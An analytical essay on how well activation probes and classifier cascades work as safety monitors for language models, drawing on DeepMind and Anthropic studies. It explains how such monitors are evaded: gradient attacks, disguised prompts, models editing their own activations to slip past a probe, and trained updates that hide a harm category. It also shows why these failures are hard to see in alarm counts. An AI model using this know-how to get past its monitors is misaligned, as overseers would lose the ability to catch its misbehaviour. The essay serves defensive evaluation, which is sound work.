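Hostile users of a hosted model can send inputs and see how the system responds, but they can't compute gradients through it. White-box tests use those gradients to find how badly a probe can fail, so the 17% of unsafe cases that the probe missed in Han and Lee's strongest attack is not an estimate of the share it would miss in normal use. Tests in which people try to get past the whole system are closer to what hostile users can do, but the results can go out of date quickly because one person can publish a successful method and many others can copy it.

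Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the probe, so the probe can't protect against them. It can still help a company that hosts such a model and keeps the probe private. Attackers then know the model's weights but not the probe's. White-box results are the closest evidence for this case, and the main unknown is how well an attack on one probe transfers to another. Bailey and colleagues' successful attacks on language-model probes are a reason for caution.

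A probe could pass every PGD test and still fail when the model changes its own representations, because none of these input attacks tests for that. This matters for probes meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reviews several studies of this problem. In one, a fine-tuned model learned to edit its activations along the direction a monitor reads, and monitors retrained on its clean activations could still be evaded. In another, which used reinforcement learning, probes that score single tokens were highly vulnerable, while attention probes and probes that take a maximum over tokens were robust.

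### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack probes on inputs that differed from the training data. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted for the same task. The selected probe computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and outputs the highest.

| Test inputs | Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
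|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | False alarm | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks | Miss | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks within very long prompts | Miss | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
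| Attacks over several turns | Miss | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automatically disguised attacks | Miss | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averages scores over all tokens. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and 899,900 harmless ones each score −1, the average is −0.999. The selected probe avoids this dilution, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

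Disguised attacks were much harder for the selected probe to detect, and it missed twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues call this test "adaptive red teaming", but in the final version a language model rewrote each request once, without feedback from the probe. An attack designed for this probe might therefore do better, although an iterative version with feedback was not significantly more successful.

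A low miss rate means little if the probe also raises many false alarms. Another probe in the same study missed only 3.9% of the disguised attacks, but it flagged 44% of ordinary very long prompts. The overall error rate is also a poor guide to security. It was 2.64% for the selected probe, even though that probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks, because the metric counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare.

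Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini, but they don't give error rates for those probes. They acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

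### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that checks Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the conversation as Claude writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the language model at 45%.

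For a month, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, which records decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The whole system used 3.5% as much computation as its predecessor.

Paid red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, defined as a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No method worked on all eight. This is better evidence about hostile users than any PGD test in the literature on language-model probes, because the red-teamers attacked the complete system and could adjust to its responses.

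The result is weaker evidence that the probe improved security. An earlier cascade without a probe had five such vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. Expert red-teamers outside the paid programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, also found methods that worked on all the questions against the earlier cascade. The lack of such a method in the later test may be partly due to who took part.

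Anthropic's more recent documents report on classifiers in general, so their results can't show how well a probe performs by itself. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some benign requests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also describes a temporarily wider margin. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

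Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. The drop can't confirm this, since either fewer false alarms or more missed attacks could cause it.

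Access rules provide another layer of protection. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Vetting doesn't depend on a classifier's score, so an attack on the classifier doesn't affect the vetting.

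### A failure that alarm counts hide

Suppose a monitor reads one million inputs, of which 100 are harmful, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 9,999 false alarms. If an attack reduces its recall from 90% to 30%, the operator sees this:

| | Before the attack | During the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs caught | 90 | 30 |
| Harmful inputs missed | 10 | 70 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
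| Total alarms | 10,089 | 10,029 |

The probe misses seven times as many cases, but total alarms fall by only 0.6%, or 60 per million inputs. False alarms alone would vary by chance by about 100 from one million inputs to the next, so nobody would notice the drop.

Reviewing a sample of unflagged inputs wouldn't help much either. Even during the attack, only about one in 14,000 is harmful, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them would find 0.7 harmful inputs on average. The operator could instead send the monitor 100 harmful test prompts every day and count how many it flags. This would reveal a general loss of recall, but not an attack that alters the attacker's own inputs, because the monitor would still catch 90 of the unaltered test prompts.

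A lower false-positive rate makes the failure easier to see. If the monitor raised only 500 alarms per million inputs, close to the refusal rate in Anthropic's shadow deployment, and 90 of them were correct, the same attack would reduce the total to 440. This 12% fall is about three times the random variation in the number of false alarms. An operator who counted only the first-stage escalations, about 55,000 per million, would again see almost no change.

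### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful inputs, and an alarm from either is enough to stop one. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same inputs, the second adds nothing and the joint miss rate is still 10%. For a correlation ρ between their misses, the joint rate is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

so even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises it from 1% to 3.7%. The false alarms also add up. Two monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs will together flag up to 2%.

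Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, a probe's scores correlated less with those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Using the probe and classifier together also stopped more attempts than using either alone. This supports combining different kinds of monitor, but the red-teamers who produced those attempts weren't trying to fool this pair. An attacker who targets both monitors looks for inputs on which both fail, which makes their failures correlated, and the 1% figure holds only if the failures are independent.

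When the second monitor checks only what the first one flags, a harmful input gets through if either monitor misses it. If their errors are independent, the miss rate is 19%, which is worse than either monitor alone. Developers avoid this by setting the first threshold low. Anthropic's probe escalated about 110 conversations for each one that the system would have refused, which leaves the second stage to sort out the false alarms. The second stage still can't catch harmful inputs that the probe misses at that low threshold.

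Another of Anthropic's monitors shows why shared errors are hard to measure. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude writes a short, hidden safety assessment after each response. It identified 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the comparison starts from that classifier's flags, it leaves out any harmful conversation that both systems missed. Anthropic uses the assessments for later review rather than blocking, and acknowledges that people who deliberately try to evade them may succeed.

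### Failure after a model update

A probe can also fail because its operator changes the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and retested the unchanged probes. The table shows how often AUROC fell by at least 0.05. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

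| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Across all updates, the frequency of a fall this large also depended on the concept being probed: it occurred in 57% of tests for private information, 36% for harmful requests and 8% for whether the model would refuse. Retraining a probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the information was still in the model but represented differently.

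Duan also repaired probes without new labels by fitting a map from the updated model's activations back to the original model's. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, a lenient standard for success, in all 111 cases that needed repair.

A probe used as a monitor can keep a nearly constant AUROC while its error rates at a fixed threshold change sharply. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate, then tested the probe at that threshold after the model's developer had released an update or finished another stage of training. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the worst case, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the comparison where the rate fell by more than half, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct, recall fell from 74% to 37%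 while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

An update, like a change of writing style, can shift harmful and harmless scores together, so that many cross the fixed threshold while AUROC stays the same. This failure is easier to notice than an input attack, which changes only the scores of the attacker's own inputs. In the Mistral case, the false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, so a monitor reading a million inputs would raise about 550 false alarms instead of roughly 10,000. In the worst case of over-flagging, it would raise about 151,000.

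| | Attack on inputs | Ordinary model update |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that change | Those of the attacker's inputs | Potentially those of all inputs |
| Number of alarms | Almost constant | Can change many times over |
| Results on stored test prompts | No change | Usually reveal the problem |
| Possible repair | Train on the new attack or add a different monitor | Reset the threshold, realign or retrain the probe |

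After a model update, the operator can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the probe's threshold so that 1% of them score above it. Shire and Kim found that this restored the false-positive rate in all nine comparisons, but did not always restore the earlier recall. The stored prompts then need protection from tampering, because when ten of 1,000 were high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was higher than every harmless prompt's score and the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful inputs.

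Someone who controls the update can also use it to attack the probe. Shire and Kim trained updates to hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three categories, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering checks on either AUROC or false positives. Testing the probe on secret harmful prompts from each category exposed all three successful attempts, but Shire and Kim chose that check after seeing the attack, and no attacker had tried to evade it.

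The experiments cover open models with up to 9 billion parameters and assume that an operator keeps the old probe and threshold after a model update. A developer who retrains the probe for each release would avoid much of the problem. For everyone else, updates may be a more common cause of failure than attacks, because they happen routinely and need no attacker.

### The case for a cheap layer

The main argument for probes is that they need little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. An operator can therefore check every token of every conversation and use the computation saved to examine suspicious conversations more closely. Without the probe, the operator may realistically have to use a smaller classifier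 that catches less. In tests on about 7,000 conversations from earlier red-teaming, the probe let fewer attacks through than the smaller of Anthropic's two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger.

When a probe screens traffic for a second stage that takes more compute, attacks the probe misses never reach that stage. The size of this problem depends on the threshold, because escalating 5.5% of traffic leaves much more room for error than escalating 0.1%. An operator can measure the remaining risk by running a random sample of red-teaming attacks through both stages, whatever the probe's score, and counting those that only the second stage catches.

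### The case against relying on probes

Attackers with access to gradients have beaten ordinary probes whenever they targeted the probes directly, as in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's tests, where accuracy at the attacked layer fell to zero. Known defences either fail under stronger attacks or, like detectors that reject inputs whose classification flips easily, reject many harmless inputs. On this view, an operator shouldn't treat a probe as a barrier at all.

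A hosted model with a private probe has some protection against these attacks. Hosted systems don't give users gradients, and Anthropic's red-teamers needed many thousands of attempts to find a single serious weakness. That many attempts also give an operator a chance to notice and suspend the accounts involved. These protections don't apply to a model whose weights are public.

The alternatives aren't robust either. Replacing the selected probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, would have halved the number of disguised attacks missed, but the model still missed 21% of them and wrongly flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the probe. It would also have cost much more.

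A probe also depends on the activations of the model it monitors. If developers use the probe's score as a training signal, the model may learn to change its activations instead of its behaviour. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the probe out of training, but ordinary fine-tuning can still shift the activations by accident. A classifier that reads only the text doesn't depend on the activations, which is a good reason to keep one even where the probe scores just as well in tests.
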